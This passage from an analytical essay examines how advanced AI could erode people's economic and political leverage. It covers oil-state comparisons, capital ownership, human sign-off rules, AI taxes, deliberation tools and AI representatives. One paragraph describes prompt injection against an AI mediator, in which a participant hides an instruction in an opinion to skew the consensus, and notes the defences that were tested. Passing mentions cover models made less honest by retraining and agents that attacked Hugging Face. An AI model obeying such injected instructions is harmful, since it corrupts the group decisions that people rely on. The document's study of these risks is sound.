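Oil states differ a great deal, though. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people still lived in abject poverty. Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by arguing that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt buy people off with public services, while those who feel safe keep the money.

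People can keep some influence over a state that doesn't need their taxes by putting pressure on its rulers. Drago and Laine doubt that this would work against a state with advanced AI, which could spot nearly every serious threat early and might put down an uprising with autonomous drones. Rulers who gave in to pressure and provided services could also withdraw them later.

Norway did better by another route. Oil provides about 30% of its state revenue, and its public fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 per person. But Norway was already a stable democracy with a competent civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research showing that most countries became less democratic after an oil discovery, while countries that were already fairly democratic avoided the damage. This suggests that much depends on the institutions a country has before the money arrives. It also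 means that oil isn't the only cause of bad government in countries whose institutions were already weak.

AI could make the incentive stronger than oil does. It won't run out, so a government has less reason to prepare for needing its people again. It can also replace the officials, soldiers and engineers whom an oil state still has to hire. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, whereas Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil.

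### The trouble with relying on payments

Taxing the companies that profit from AI and paying everyone an income could replace lost wages, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this shifts the burden from the economy to the state. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes depends on their work and cooperation. If all citizens live on government payments instead, the government gains economic leverage over them just when it has less need to keep them content.

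Drago and Laine want governments to prepare such payments anyway. One option is a sovereign wealth fund that owns stakes in highly automated companies and must pay a set percentage directly to citizens. Another is a constitutional duty to meet basic needs. Either would leave ministers less discretion than an annual budget does. But courts would have to enforce either one against the government, and Drago and Laine think that institutional remedies won't stay stable if incentives keep working against them.

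### Whether owning capital would be enough

People may not need to be useful if they own the machines. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, makes this the centre of his reply to Kulveit and colleagues. Wages may disappear, he argues, but people will by default still own the capital, and they can have AI systems invest it for them. He then considers what the AI systems themselves might earn:

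- If they earn nothing, all income is income from capital and goes to people.
- If they earn wages, competition may push the wages down to what it costs to run them, because companies can quickly make more AI systems. They would then have nothing left to save.
- If they earn more than that, governments can tax their income at over 50% and give the money to people.

Davidson accepts that only a small fraction of people own much capital. He therefore expects power concentration, in which a few people keep control and most lose it, and thinks the disempowerment of everyone is about ten times less likely if alignment is solved. To spread ownership, he suggests that the government use AI taxes to give everyone a sum of money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the interest. People would then have an income that didn't depend on a new political decision every year.

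Replying in the comments on Davidson's post, Kulveit doubted that people could easily own a representative slice of an economy during radical technological change. He also argued that property rights and taxes depend on a state that enforces them, so the plan relies more on the state. And people may nominally receive an income without controlling it. His example was Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which still collects money in the king's name although the king has almost no say in how the government spends it.

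In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Millidge (2025) argues against the idea that humanity could live as a rentier class on the output of an AI economy. His main example, as Kulveit and colleagues summarise it, is England's landed aristocracy, which held a very strong position at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs because the new wealth came from things it didn't own.

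If the economy grows by 15% a year while the companies in a person's fund, mostly older ones, grow by 3%, then after 20 years the fund will be 1.8 times as large and the economy 16 times as large. The person will be richer but have less influence, because their share of the economy will have shrunk to about a ninth of what it was. Davidson's spending rule could have the same effect even with perfectly chosen investments. If people spent the whole return each year, their funds would stay the same size while the economy grew.

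Davidson answered that people would have AI systems invest for them, much as venture capitalists do now, and asked why the state would matter more than it does today, since all property already depends on it. Another commenter, replying on Kulveit's behalf, pointed out that a worker who loses her savings can still earn, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. The commenter also noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A third commenter replied that this barrier would hold back AI systems at least as much, and Davidson concluded that it favours the people who are legally allowed to invest.

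They also disagreed about AI systems' wages. If every AI system earned only its running costs, none could save. But a critic in the thread observed that, by the same reasoning, companies would never grow, yet some earn more than they spend, invest the difference and gain a lasting advantage from their size. Davidson conceded that wages probably wouldn't fall as far as running costs. The critic also expected taxes on machine income to be about as hard to collect as corporate income taxes, since an AI business could blur the line between consumption, trade, employment and investment.

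Davidson argues persuasively that some owners would keep control, at least if their AI systems serve them honestly. For most people, Kulveit and Millidge have the better case. A grant to everyone would help, and it would be easiest to pass while governments still need voters' work as well as their votes. But it would protect people only as long as later governments respected it, and if one didn't, people could no longer put pressure on it by withholding their labour.

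### Requiring a person's approval

A *human sign-off rule* requires a person to make a decision, or to approve an AI system's decision before it takes effect, so the institution has to keep people who can do that. Because these people can refuse, delay or complain, the institution has to take some account of what they think. This may matter most where the state uses force. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services, and that those people can refuse orders or let others overthrow the government. If only a person could order an arrest, some of that restraint would remain even if everything else were automated.

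The people who sign gain the leverage, and the public gains it only through them. The agency's claimants benefit if caseworkers have enough time to notice an injustice and enough job security to act on it.

Some laws already contain rules of this kind. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and national laws, but under the first two, the person can still ask for a human to intervene. The word "solely" could let an organization avoid the rule by adding a token human step. The EU's highest court made this harder in 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that an automated credit score can itself count as the decision if a lender draws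 strongly on it.

The EU's AI Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd. Once that part of the Act applies, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the Act allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. California's September 2026 law on AI-only firing decisions raises a similar difficulty, because someone has to say how much a manager must do before a dismissal no longer counts as made by AI alone.

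People who sign off on automated decisions may not use their own judgement. In flight-simulator experiments in the 1990s, people with an automated aid overlooked problems that the aid failed to report, and some followed its wrong advice even when their other instruments contradicted it. Psychologists called this automation bias. Those aids were crude, whereas a reviewer today may face a system that is usually right and gives a fluent reason for every decision.

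Better AI may make the problem worse. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 professional recruiters assess job applications with AI help of varying quality. Those given better AI spent less time and effort and made less accurate assessments than those given weaker AI. If this holds for caseworkers, their approval will be a weaker check as the agents improve.

Heavy workloads can reduce human approval to a formality. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months after an algorithm flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A doctor signed each refusal, but 1.2 seconds is too short for medical judgement. Cigna said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings.

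People sometimes supervise AI systems actively without approving each step. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users of its coding tool let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have stopped routinely approving actions and instead stepped in when something looked wrong. These users wanted the software to work and could see when it didn't. A caseworker with a daily quota has less reason to step in and doesn't see the person harmed by a wrong refusal.

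The ministry could make approval more meaningful by limiting the number of cases caseworkers review per hour, or by having them record their own view before they see the agent's. It would also have to keep training new caseworkers. Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first and then automate upwards, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop learning skills that AI will soon have. A rule that only an experienced caseworker may approve a refusal would do little if the ministry had hired no beginners for 20 years, because few experienced caseworkers would be left.

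### Limits on what AI systems may own and run

Drago and Laine want lawmakers to ban AI systems from owning assets or shares, serving as company executives, or sitting on boards. The ban would ensure that every chain of ownership ends with people, whom governments can tax and courts can hold responsible. They admit it sounds silly now, but want the principle in law before AI systems are good enough for companies to try giving them these roles. Davidson disagrees with much of the case for keeping people in charge, but would also want a person to own any company that AI systems run, unless there was strong evidence that the systems were deeply aligned.

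Such a ban determines who holds the title, but the title may carry little control. A human director can sign whatever an AI adviser proposes, and a single person can own any number of automated companies. The ban therefore helps prevent AI systems from accumulating property of their own, but does almost nothing to prevent ten families from owning everything.

Kulveit and colleagues also propose limits on AI autonomy in particular fields. At the agency, AI agents could be allowed to pay claims without human approval but not to refuse a hardship exception. People with good claims wouldn't have to wait for a caseworker, and the ministry would still need people who understand hardship cases and see the claimants whom the rules treat worst.

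### Taxing AI to pay for human work

People pay income tax on their work, and their employers pay social contributions and must respect minimum wages and safety standards, while AI systems face few equivalent taxes or rules. Kulveit and colleagues suggest progressive taxes on revenue from AI, partly to redistribute money and partly to subsidise human participation in key sectors. Unlike a person on a basic income, a person with a subsidised job can withdraw her work.

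How many jobs could a tax support? Drago and Laine imagine an AI system that does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs, which implies a cost of at least $50,000 for the employee. Suppose the government taxes spending on such systems and uses all the revenue to make people as cheap to employ as AI. If w is the yearly cost of a person, a the cost of the AI system that could replace them and t the tax rate, then:

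share of jobs that people keep = t × a / (w − a)

With a 50% tax the share is 0.5 × 10,000 / 40,000, or 12.5%, which would save the jobs of 125 of the agency's 1,000 caseworkers. If the price of the AI system falls to $1,000, the same tax would save about 10. As AI gets cheaper, the tax raises less money and employers have more reason to replace people.

A tax on what employers save by using AI would avoid this. If the government took 50% of the savings and spent the money in the same way, people could keep half the jobs whatever AI cost. But the tax office would have to work out what it would have cost to have a person do each job, which it couldn't do for work that only AI has ever done. Employers would also have a strong incentive to understate their savings.

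A more basic problem with subsidising work is that it preserves people's leverage only in jobs they still do better than AI, or that the law reserves for them. If an AI agent could take over a caseworker's job tomorrow with no loss of quality, a strike by caseworkers would not disrupt the ministry's work, and their jobs would depend on the government's goodwill, much as benefit payments do. The subsidy might still help by preserving skills, so that a ministry that regretted automating could return to human staff.

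### Building AI that needs a person

Drago and Laine put more hope in changing the technology. They want developers to build AI that makes workers more capable instead of replacing them. Institutions would then keep investing in people out of self-interest, without needing a rule that someone could evade. More people would also have time to acquire money, data and expertise in an economy that uses AI.

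They compare the effect with older changes in the technology of war. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of chariot warriors could have weapons made of it, and they came to dominate. Iron made it possible to arm much of the population, so rulers needed mass armies, and power and wealth became less concentrated.

Complementary AI might plan a task or gather information for it, and leave the goals and the exceptions to a person. Drago and Laine also list better interfaces, so that people can direct AI systems quickly, and models that a small business can adapt to its local knowledge. A system that costs $20,000 a year is a bargain for a company that wants to replace an employee, but few individuals could afford one to compete with that company, so Drago and Laine favour cheap and open models.

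Drago and Laine expect AI eventually to outcompete people at most work, even if it is first built to complement them. People would then own assets, delegate work and set goals, with the help of AI systems that each act for one person. Delaying that change would give voters time to organise before they lost their bargaining power. Drago and Laine point to Russia in the 1990s, where an abrupt economic transition let a few oligarchs seize most of the country's resources. They also admit that AI that complements workers may raise the rewards for exceptional talent and so increase inequality.

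Drago and Laine's estimate of how much time there is now looks too long. In April 2025 they estimated that AI systems were almost seven years from being able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person a month. They assumed that the length of task AI can handle would keep doubling every seven months, so the gap was about 12 doublings. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and Anthropic later estimated roughly four months. At those rates, 12 doublings take three to four years. Drago and Laine did warn that progress might speed up. They also noted that METR's tasks are clearly defined, and that vague work that depends on context should take longer.

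In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubts that the usual proposals are the best ones and prefers narrower measures that achieve more for the effort. He had raised his doubts about complementary AI with Raymond Douglas, one of Kulveit's co-authors, who had recommended more work on it. Greenblatt assumed that AI would soon automate everything anyway, so complementary AI would either delay this slightly or make people somewhat more capable until then, and he didn't see why either would help much.

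Douglas agreed that full automation would probably come eventually. But he thought it was valuable to lengthen the period in which a person with AI outperforms AI alone, because that was an especially important time to get useful things done. He also suspected that developers build general-purpose agents because they are an easy and natural target. If developers had other designs to aim for, some investment might move away from replacing people.

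Greenblatt was sceptical about this last effect, because the best way to make AI more helpful to people is probably to make it more capable in general, which also makes it better at replacing them. More useful products also attract more investment in AI of every kind. Another participant added that automating 90% of a job brings a company little, because it still has to employ someone for the rest, so most of the profit comes from automating the last part.

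Greenblatt is probably right that friendlier products won't delay automation by much. Douglas's other argument doesn't depend on a delay, since it is about what people manage to do while they still matter. The rapid rise in the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads suggests that this period may be short in some fields.

### Limits that cost more each year

Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more a limit costs companies, the more reason they have to get around it.

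At the agency, the cost of correcting each mistake rises as the agents improve. Suppose a caseworker must spend 30 minutes on each of the agency's two million yearly decisions. At 1,600 hours a year, this takes 625 caseworkers and costs about $31 million. If caseworkers spend only two minutes on each decision, 42 are enough, at about $2 million, so the ministry can save $29 million a year by obeying the rule on paper only. If careful review catches every mistake and the agents are wrong in one case in 100, it catches 20,000 mistakes at about $1,560 each. If the agents improve to one in 10,000, it catches 200 at about $156,000 each. A finance minister will see the rising price of each corrected mistake, but the influence that caseworkers keep by being necessary doesn't appear in the accounts.

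The rule also has drawbacks for the people it should protect. Careful review takes up staff whom the ministry could have assigned to help claimants, and it may add mistakes if caseworkers overrule agents that were right. Davidson thinks it could be a grave error to refuse to hand decisions to AI systems once there is strong evidence that they are deeply aligned, and he compares human decision-makers at that stage to a ten-year-old making big decisions. His comparison is fair if only accuracy matters, but the case for keeping people necessary is that they can object when the institution stops serving them, even if it applies its rules accurately.

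Companies and officials can also evade a limit without breaking it. A firm can make an AI system an "adviser" whose advice nobody ever rejects, or move the automated work to a country without the rule. Limits lose force, too, when rivals abroad don't adopt them. Douglas has written that red tape against gradual disempowerment is basically doomed in the long term but crucial in the short term, and that the hard part is finding barriers that are clear, useful and feasible.

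Some costly limits have lasted. Rich countries have prevented most child labour for generations, even though employers could save money by hiring children. The people who defended those laws had votes and unions, and employers needed their labour. A rule requiring human sign-off has to preserve the kind of power people would need to defend it, so a few years of token enforcement make the rule harder to restore.

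Some limits also cause little disruption when they are introduced. Companies that don't yet want an AI system on the board lose nothing if the law forbids one. A rule that people must decide hardship refusals is easiest for the ministry to follow while it still has caseworkers who know how to decide them.

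## Rebuilding institutions and giving people AI representatives

Keeping limits on AI means giving up more as AI improves, so Kulveit and colleagues also propose changes that could be effective even if AI systems did most of the work. People would keep their influence through institutions that have to answer to them. The proposals include faster and more representative democratic procedures, laws that people can still understand, tools for forecasting and bargaining, and AI representatives that each act for one person's interests in markets, law or politics.

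### Deliberation with an AI mediator

The benefits agency's agents could rewrite their guidance every week, while voters choose a government every few years. Citizens' assemblies let ordinary people hear evidence, debate and recommend a policy between elections, but they are slow and expensive to convene and involve very few people.

AI systems could do part of the work of citizens' assemblies. *Agora* (2026), which describes software for teaching people to find consensus, cites a list of eleven possible uses, from setting the agenda to drafting the final statement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine in a large British study published in 2024. It drafts a group statement from participants' written opinions, then revises the draft in response to their criticisms.

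*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) summarises the results. The system found common ground better than human mediators did, and groups were less divided after the exercise. Participants approved of the revised statements more than the first drafts, even allowing for the extra effort they had put in. At first the system weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their size, but it gave minorities too much weight after receiving the critiques. The study shows that an AI system can write a statement people accept, but not that a government would act on it.

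Unlike a human mediator, an AI mediator is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a participant hides an instruction to the system inside an opinion. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, simulated such attacks with data from a 2023 British deliberation. Attackers could aim to amplify one view, suppress another or redirect the consensus, and their success depended on how evenly opinion was divided and on the rhetoric they used. He also tested defences, including a detector for injected instructions and training that makes the system more resistant.

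### Laws that people can still read

Kulveit and colleagues want AI systems or their outputs to stay understandable enough for people to navigate law, official procedures and science on their own. If only machines can understand a statute, a citizen who wants to judge it has to rely on a machine's explanation.

A legislature could make this requirement testable. Each year the ministry might give 200 randomly chosen adults its rulebook and 30 invented claims, and ask them to predict the decisions without help from AI. The rules would pass if the typical reader got 24 right. Fluent explanations written after each decision wouldn't be enough, because readers would have to apply the rules to new cases.

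Simpler rules can make the agency less accurate. Suppose its detailed rules, with hundreds of exceptions, treat claimants most fairly, and the best rulebook that passes the test gives a different answer in 3% of two million claims a year, or 60,000 claims. A legislature might accept this loss of accuracy so that voters can argue about the law. A rule that everyone understands can also stay unjust if nobody has the power to change it.

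### Forecasts and pledges

Kulveit and colleagues suggest investing in forecasting tools such as conditional prediction markets. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price is a rough estimate of the event's probability. A conditional market cancels all trades unless a stated condition is met.

For example, before the ministry cuts its caseworkers from 600 to 250, it could open two prediction markets on the risk that, five years later, it couldn't rebuild a trained staff of 1,000 within two years. One market counts only if the cut goes ahead, and the other only if it doesn't. If a contract that pays $1 when the ministry can't rebuild costs 40 cents in the first market and 10 cents in the second, traders think the risk is 30 percentage points higher with the cut.

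The gap might not measure the effect of the cut itself, because a ministry that goes ahead despite warnings may care little about expertise and might have lost it anyway. Traders also need a definition of "unable to rebuild" that lets them settle bets without a dispute. A minister who likes the savings can also ignore even a perfect forecast.

Bargaining tools would help people act together on what they learn. A voter might pledge to oppose any party that closes the appeals office if 300,000 others sign the same pledge. Software could look for wording that many people would accept and check that each signature came from a real person. In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, Greenblatt agrees that AI-enabled contracts and coordination would be useful, and that AI could speed up key government processes, but he finds them hard to advance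 now. Rudolf Laine, who co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, replied that governments would be more willing to adopt a new method if it had a record of use at scale, so people should start trying such methods.

### A simulation of institutional decay

Institutions also need staff who can understand a forecast or question an AI system's recommendation. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, a paper from March, models how an institution might lose them. AI systems that compete for attention push dramatic events to the top of the agenda. Officials rush from one crisis to the next, specialists in prevention leave or move to emergency work, and the institution hands more decisions to AI. It then has fewer people who can tell whether that was wise. The core of the model is one equation:

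next C = C × (1 − δD − α)

C is the institution's capacity to contest and change what the AI systems recommend, and D is the share of decisions made without human deliberation. The rate δ is the yearly loss from delegating, and α is a further loss in years when the capacity goes unused. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09. With these values, capacity takes 15 to 20 years to fall below the level from which recovery is realistic.

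Sahoo also compares remedies. Either public registers for challenging AI decisions or minimum attention for high-impact problems delays the threshold to about 25 years. Protected budgets for prevention work delay it to about 38 years. The full package adds decisions reserved for human deliberation, separate forums for debating values, and barriers that stop economic power from buying political power. Sahoo reports that capacity recovers with the full package.

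The results mostly follow directly from the assumptions. If an institution delegates everything and never uses its capacity, it loses 17% a year and has less than 5% left after about 16 years. Sahoo also ran a slow scenario (annual loss rates of 0.03 and 0.02) and a fast one (0.15 and 0.15), which gave 40–50 years and 8–12 years. The same arithmetic gives 58 years and 8 years.

He treats it as a robust finding that all three scenarios reach a threshold, but δD and α can only lower capacity C or leave it level. Enough years of delegation will therefore take C below any threshold. For the same reason, this equation alone cannot produce the recovery he reports for the full package.

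The two rates come from research on other subjects, including outsourced manufacturing, military contractors and human memory, and some citations are a poor match for their claims. Sahoo cites a paper called *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory* as evidence that people lose 10–20% of complex skills per month. He takes his figure of 8% a year for the privatisation of British prisons from a 1989 book, but Britain's first privately run prison opened in 1992. A loss of 10% a month would compound to about 72% a year, far more than the 9% he uses.

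As a historical check, Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and from 86% to 52% of all federal spending. Those figures imply a total budget of about $175 billion, but the government spent roughly $2.7 trillion in 2007. The percentages must refer to a much smaller group of programmes, so the decline depends heavily on which ones he counted.

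The simulation is therefore a hypothesis written as an equation, and it gives no evidence about how many years a real institution has. The agency could test the hypothesis by measuring each year how many caseworkers can still decide a difficult claim correctly without the agents. Sahoo's warning about what he calls legitimacy laundering does not depend on the simulation's numbers. A register of challenges can make delegation look accountable even if AI auditors reject nearly every challenge. The ministry could guard against this by publishing how many challenges humans reviewed and how many succeeded.

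### Aligning whole systems

Kulveit and colleagues don't expect such measures to be enough in the long run. They call for research on *system-wide alignment*, meaning how to keep a whole civilisation of people, institutions and AI systems serving human interests. This includes how many AI systems and their operators affect one another, whereas intent alignment concerns a single AI system and its operator.

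Suppose a news company's AI system finds that stories about benefit fraud hold readers' attention. A party's AI adviser detects the readers' anger and recommends stricter benefit rules, and the party wins an election on them. The ministry's AI agents apply the new rules, and the additional refused claims lead to more stories. Each AI system has done what its operator asked, but many of the voters might reject the result if they saw the whole chain of events.

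This system has no operator above it whose wishes could define success, and researchers have no accepted test for it. Greenblatt considers the problem relatively hard and would leave it to AI advisers aligned with individual people, who could pool money for the research. Laine doubted that AI systems good at improving measurable scores would do real work on such questions, and he wanted very good representatives, carefully aligned to individuals, before AI systems took on that research. The experiments on automated alignment research support his doubt, since their agents needed a benchmark to optimise.

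### What a representative would do

Greenblatt describes a representative that advises a person on how to advance her interests and pursues them directly when she tells it to. It might invest her savings as skilfully as a rich family's adviser would. It would warn her when shareholders were losing control of a company or voters were about to lose control of a government. It would point out likely mistakes unless she asked it not to.

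Such a system could act as a *delegate*, which votes as its client would, or as a *trustee*, which acts for her long-term good even against her immediate wishes. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) observes that researchers usually grade AI representatives as delegates, by how well they predict people's answers. At the agency, a delegate might vote for faster payments because the claimant wants money this month, while a trustee might vote to keep the caseworkers she will need if a payment stops. But she would struggle to tell a faithful trustee from one that had replaced her judgement with its own.

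Gudiño-Rosero tested AI delegates with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers chose between random pairs drawn from 67 policies in the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. He fine-tuned six language models on these choices and on details such as age and political orientation, then had them predict choices they had not seen. The models predicted better than a rule that assumed each person always backs the proposals of the candidate on their side of politics. Adding the models' predictions to a sample of volunteers also gave a better estimate of the whole group's preferences than the sample alone.

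A party-line rule is a weak baseline, though, and a correct prediction doesn't show that a person would make the same choice after thinking it over. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) cites earlier findings that language models can predict majority groups better than minorities and can caricature the groups they imitate. Detailed information about the individual reduces the problem. The paper proposes that AI representatives vote shares according to their owners' preferences, which would give a say to small investors, who seldom vote.

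### A live trial of delegated deliberation

Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, went further and let agents take part in discussions while their users were away. On their public website, an agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of the user's views. At set intervals it looks through the open discussions, joins those it judges it knows enough about, and writes an opinion on the user's behalf. Agents can also propose a joint statement, and each agent ranks all the proposals. A voting method that compares the proposals in pairs picks the winner. Users can edit anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them one of the agent's actions to review.

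By May 2026 the site had 159 agents, 140 discussions and 2,404 opinions. Low and colleagues scored the similarity of opinions within the same discussion, with 1 meaning practically the same. Opinions that agents wrote alone had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed its user on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions, and opinions from agents that users ran on their own software were about as similar (0.747).

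The most likely explanation is that the language model's tendencies fill the gaps in what the agent knows about its user. The evidence is thin, because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the people who were interviewed may differ from those who weren't. But if it holds, a thousand representatives could express just a few opinions, repeated many times.

Two AI judges rated the winning statements as more representative of the agents than those from nine other methods. But the winning statements were vague, scoring 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for whether a policymaker could act on them. Statements from a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9.

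The safeguard against misrepresentation was that users could correct their agents, but they seldom did. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions through the site, only 8 revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied with the opinions, but users who never looked at them had no way to judge. Correcting an agent's memory changed only its future opinions, so earlier mistakes remained unless the user found and fixed each one. This takes more work the more opinions an agent has submitted.

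Clients may also mislead their own agents. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) uses game theory to analyse this, treating what people tell their representatives as a strategic choice. A claimant who would accept a 10% rise might tell her agent to insist on 20%, expecting a compromise. If everyone does this, the agents will try to reconcile positions that nobody holds.

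### Mandatory interoperability

A representative is only as loyal as its training, and at present the company that builds the model decides most of that. Publishing the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, would let anyone retrain it. Greenblatt thinks governments would find it hard to force companies to do this with highly capable models, and that it would be very dangerous, partly because it would make help with biological weapons available to anyone. He proposes *mandatory interoperability* instead. A law or norm would require AI companies to let outsiders customise and align their models without handing over the weights. At the agency it might work like this:

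1. A claimants' association hires a specialist firm to build a representative for its members.
2. The firm sends the AI company example conversations and a way of scoring each piece of text the model produces.
3. The company's servers run the model on the examples, calculate how each weight should change to improve the score, and update a private copy.
4. The firm tests the copy, examines its internal activity with probes if it wishes, and repeats the process.
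5. Members use the finished copy through the company's servers, and the weights never leave them.

This requires much deeper access than is needed to write instructions for a chatbot. To stop the company from tampering, inspectors could check how it provides the service. Greenblatt thinks it might be more robust to make companies deposit their model weights with several secure third parties, which would run the service themselves, although each extra copy adds to the risk of theft. A separate layer would block uses such as bioweapons research. The company would have to sell access as a commodity, without terms of service that give it substantial control over what customers do.

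He compares this with rules that separate the owner of a telephone or power network from the firms that sell services over it. Another precedent is Chromium, the shared software underneath many competing web browsers. David Bau and others are pursuing something similar through the NDIF project, though it has concentrated on letting researchers look inside AI models.

Greenblatt ranks this above spreading AI through the economy partly because companies already have huge incentives to make AI useful to businesses, so campaigners would add little there. His proposal would create competition over how well a model serves its user. AI companies could still earn roughly what they earn now, so they should be less hostile to it than to publishing their models. He also thinks the problem would be mostly solved if aligned representatives helped people use the power they already have. He wrote the list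 in about an hour and a half and describes it as quick guesses.

One commenter doubted that retraining would matter much, because models already try to be helpful and most people's personal data would mostly fit in a prompt. The commenter also argued that retraining would still let AI companies keep their profits and use better models than the public can. Another replied that competing firms could capture some of the profit. Greenblatt proposes more frequent releases to address the gap in models. Such a gap can exist, since most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model.

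Retraining can also make a model less honest, as with o3 and o4-mini, so inspectors would need to test each firm's retrained version as well as the original model.

### Representatives of unequal strength

Kulveit replied to Greenblatt in June 2025 with *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*. He supports building representatives, and his own paper recommends them, but he points out that states and companies will have them too, and can pay for stronger ones. Today a person suing a large company faces a better legal team, but everyone on it is human, and a clever claimant can sometimes outwit them. Kulveit expects a cheap model to lose to an expensive one with far more computing power. A company also gains more than an individual from using AI, because today it has to split its thinking among many people who coordinate badly.

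Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gives some evidence about unequal agents. Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a $100 budget. AI agents then spent a week advertising, haggling and closing deals for them with no human involvement. In the version that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then exchanged the real goods.

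The company ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its frontier model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The mean price was about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

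The people with weaker agents did not notice. They rated their deals about as fair as everyone else did (4.06 against 4.05, on a scale where 4 means an even deal). Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the deals Haiku got them. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no detectable difference, so clients could not make up for a weaker model with tougher instructions.

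This was a friendly market among volunteers at one company, and the goods were cheap. Its results still undermine one of the hopes for AI representatives, which is that people would notice when theirs was failing them and switch to another. A claimant whose agent argues her appeal against the ministry's agent can't see how the appeal would have gone with a different agent.

A commenter on Greenblatt's post made a related objection about timing. Until AI systems are strong enough that the user's skill doesn't matter, corporate lawyers will use them better than an overworked person can. By then, that person may already have lost her influence.

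### Who pays for them and who controls them

The same commenter asked who would supply representatives to people who no longer earn anything. Some central body would have to train each representative to be loyal to its client and pay for the computing. A government could make the seemingly reasonable demand that every representative put the law before its client, and then rewrite the law. Powerful groups would also have a motive to dismantle the scheme, because it would be the main threat to their position.

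Another commenter replied that powerful groups don't all act together. Some would try to corrupt the scheme and others to defend it, and if several had strong models of their own, none could easily change the rules alone. Greenblatt's proposal helps here as well, because a client who distrusts one supplier could go to another. But even with competing suppliers, taxes would have to pay for poor clients, and one set of rules on misuse would apply to everybody. A government could stretch those rules to cover a representative that helped a million people organise a tax strike.

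### Representatives with equal computing power

If every person, company and ministry had an equally capable representative, Kulveit's objection about stronger models would no longer apply. But he also considers a version in which companies have more copies of the same model. A company's copies can share information and work towards one goal, while the agents of a million claimants each serve a different client and still have to agree on something. One commenter thought that such agents would coordinate much better than people do, provided their clients shared some values. The coordination objection is weaker but still stands, because the trials show only that AI systems can produce statements that people or agents accept. They did not test whether agents could hold a coalition together against an opponent that offers some members a better deal.

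Another commenter proposed a government-run system in which each citizen has an equally powerful agent, and the agents debate under fixed rules, as in a parliament. He added that the government would have to ban competing AI systems, because otherwise rich and reckless users would pull ahead. Capture would be harder to avoid under this proposal, because a body that runs every citizen's agent and can enforce such a ban is a much more attractive target than a subsidy office. A further commenter noted that wealth would remain a problem even with equally powerful agents, since some profitable strategies are open only to people who start with a lot of capital.

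Equal computing power does nothing for clients with nothing to bargain with. A simple model of bargaining gives each side what it could get alone, plus a share of whatever the deal adds:

pay = a + s × (V − m − a)

V is the value that a caseworker and the ministry produce together, m is what the ministry could produce without her, a is what she could earn elsewhere, and s is the share of the gain from working together (V − m − a) that her negotiator wins. If V is $100,000, m is $40,000 and a is $20,000, she gets $40,000 when the two sides' negotiators are equally good (s = 0.5). If better AI raises m to $75,000, she gets $22,500 with the same negotiator and $24,500 with one who wins 90% of the gain. Once m passes $80,000, she and the ministry produce less together than apart, so no deal can benefit both.

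Greenblatt thinks people must get AI representatives early, while they still have wages, savings and votes to use. Kulveit doubts that technology will be enough by itself, and thinks people also need "something like a state, aligned with empowering its citizens". Votes may give people leverage for longer than wages do, because a ministry can replace its caseworkers with machines even while the law counts only people's votes.

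## Restraining the race to automate

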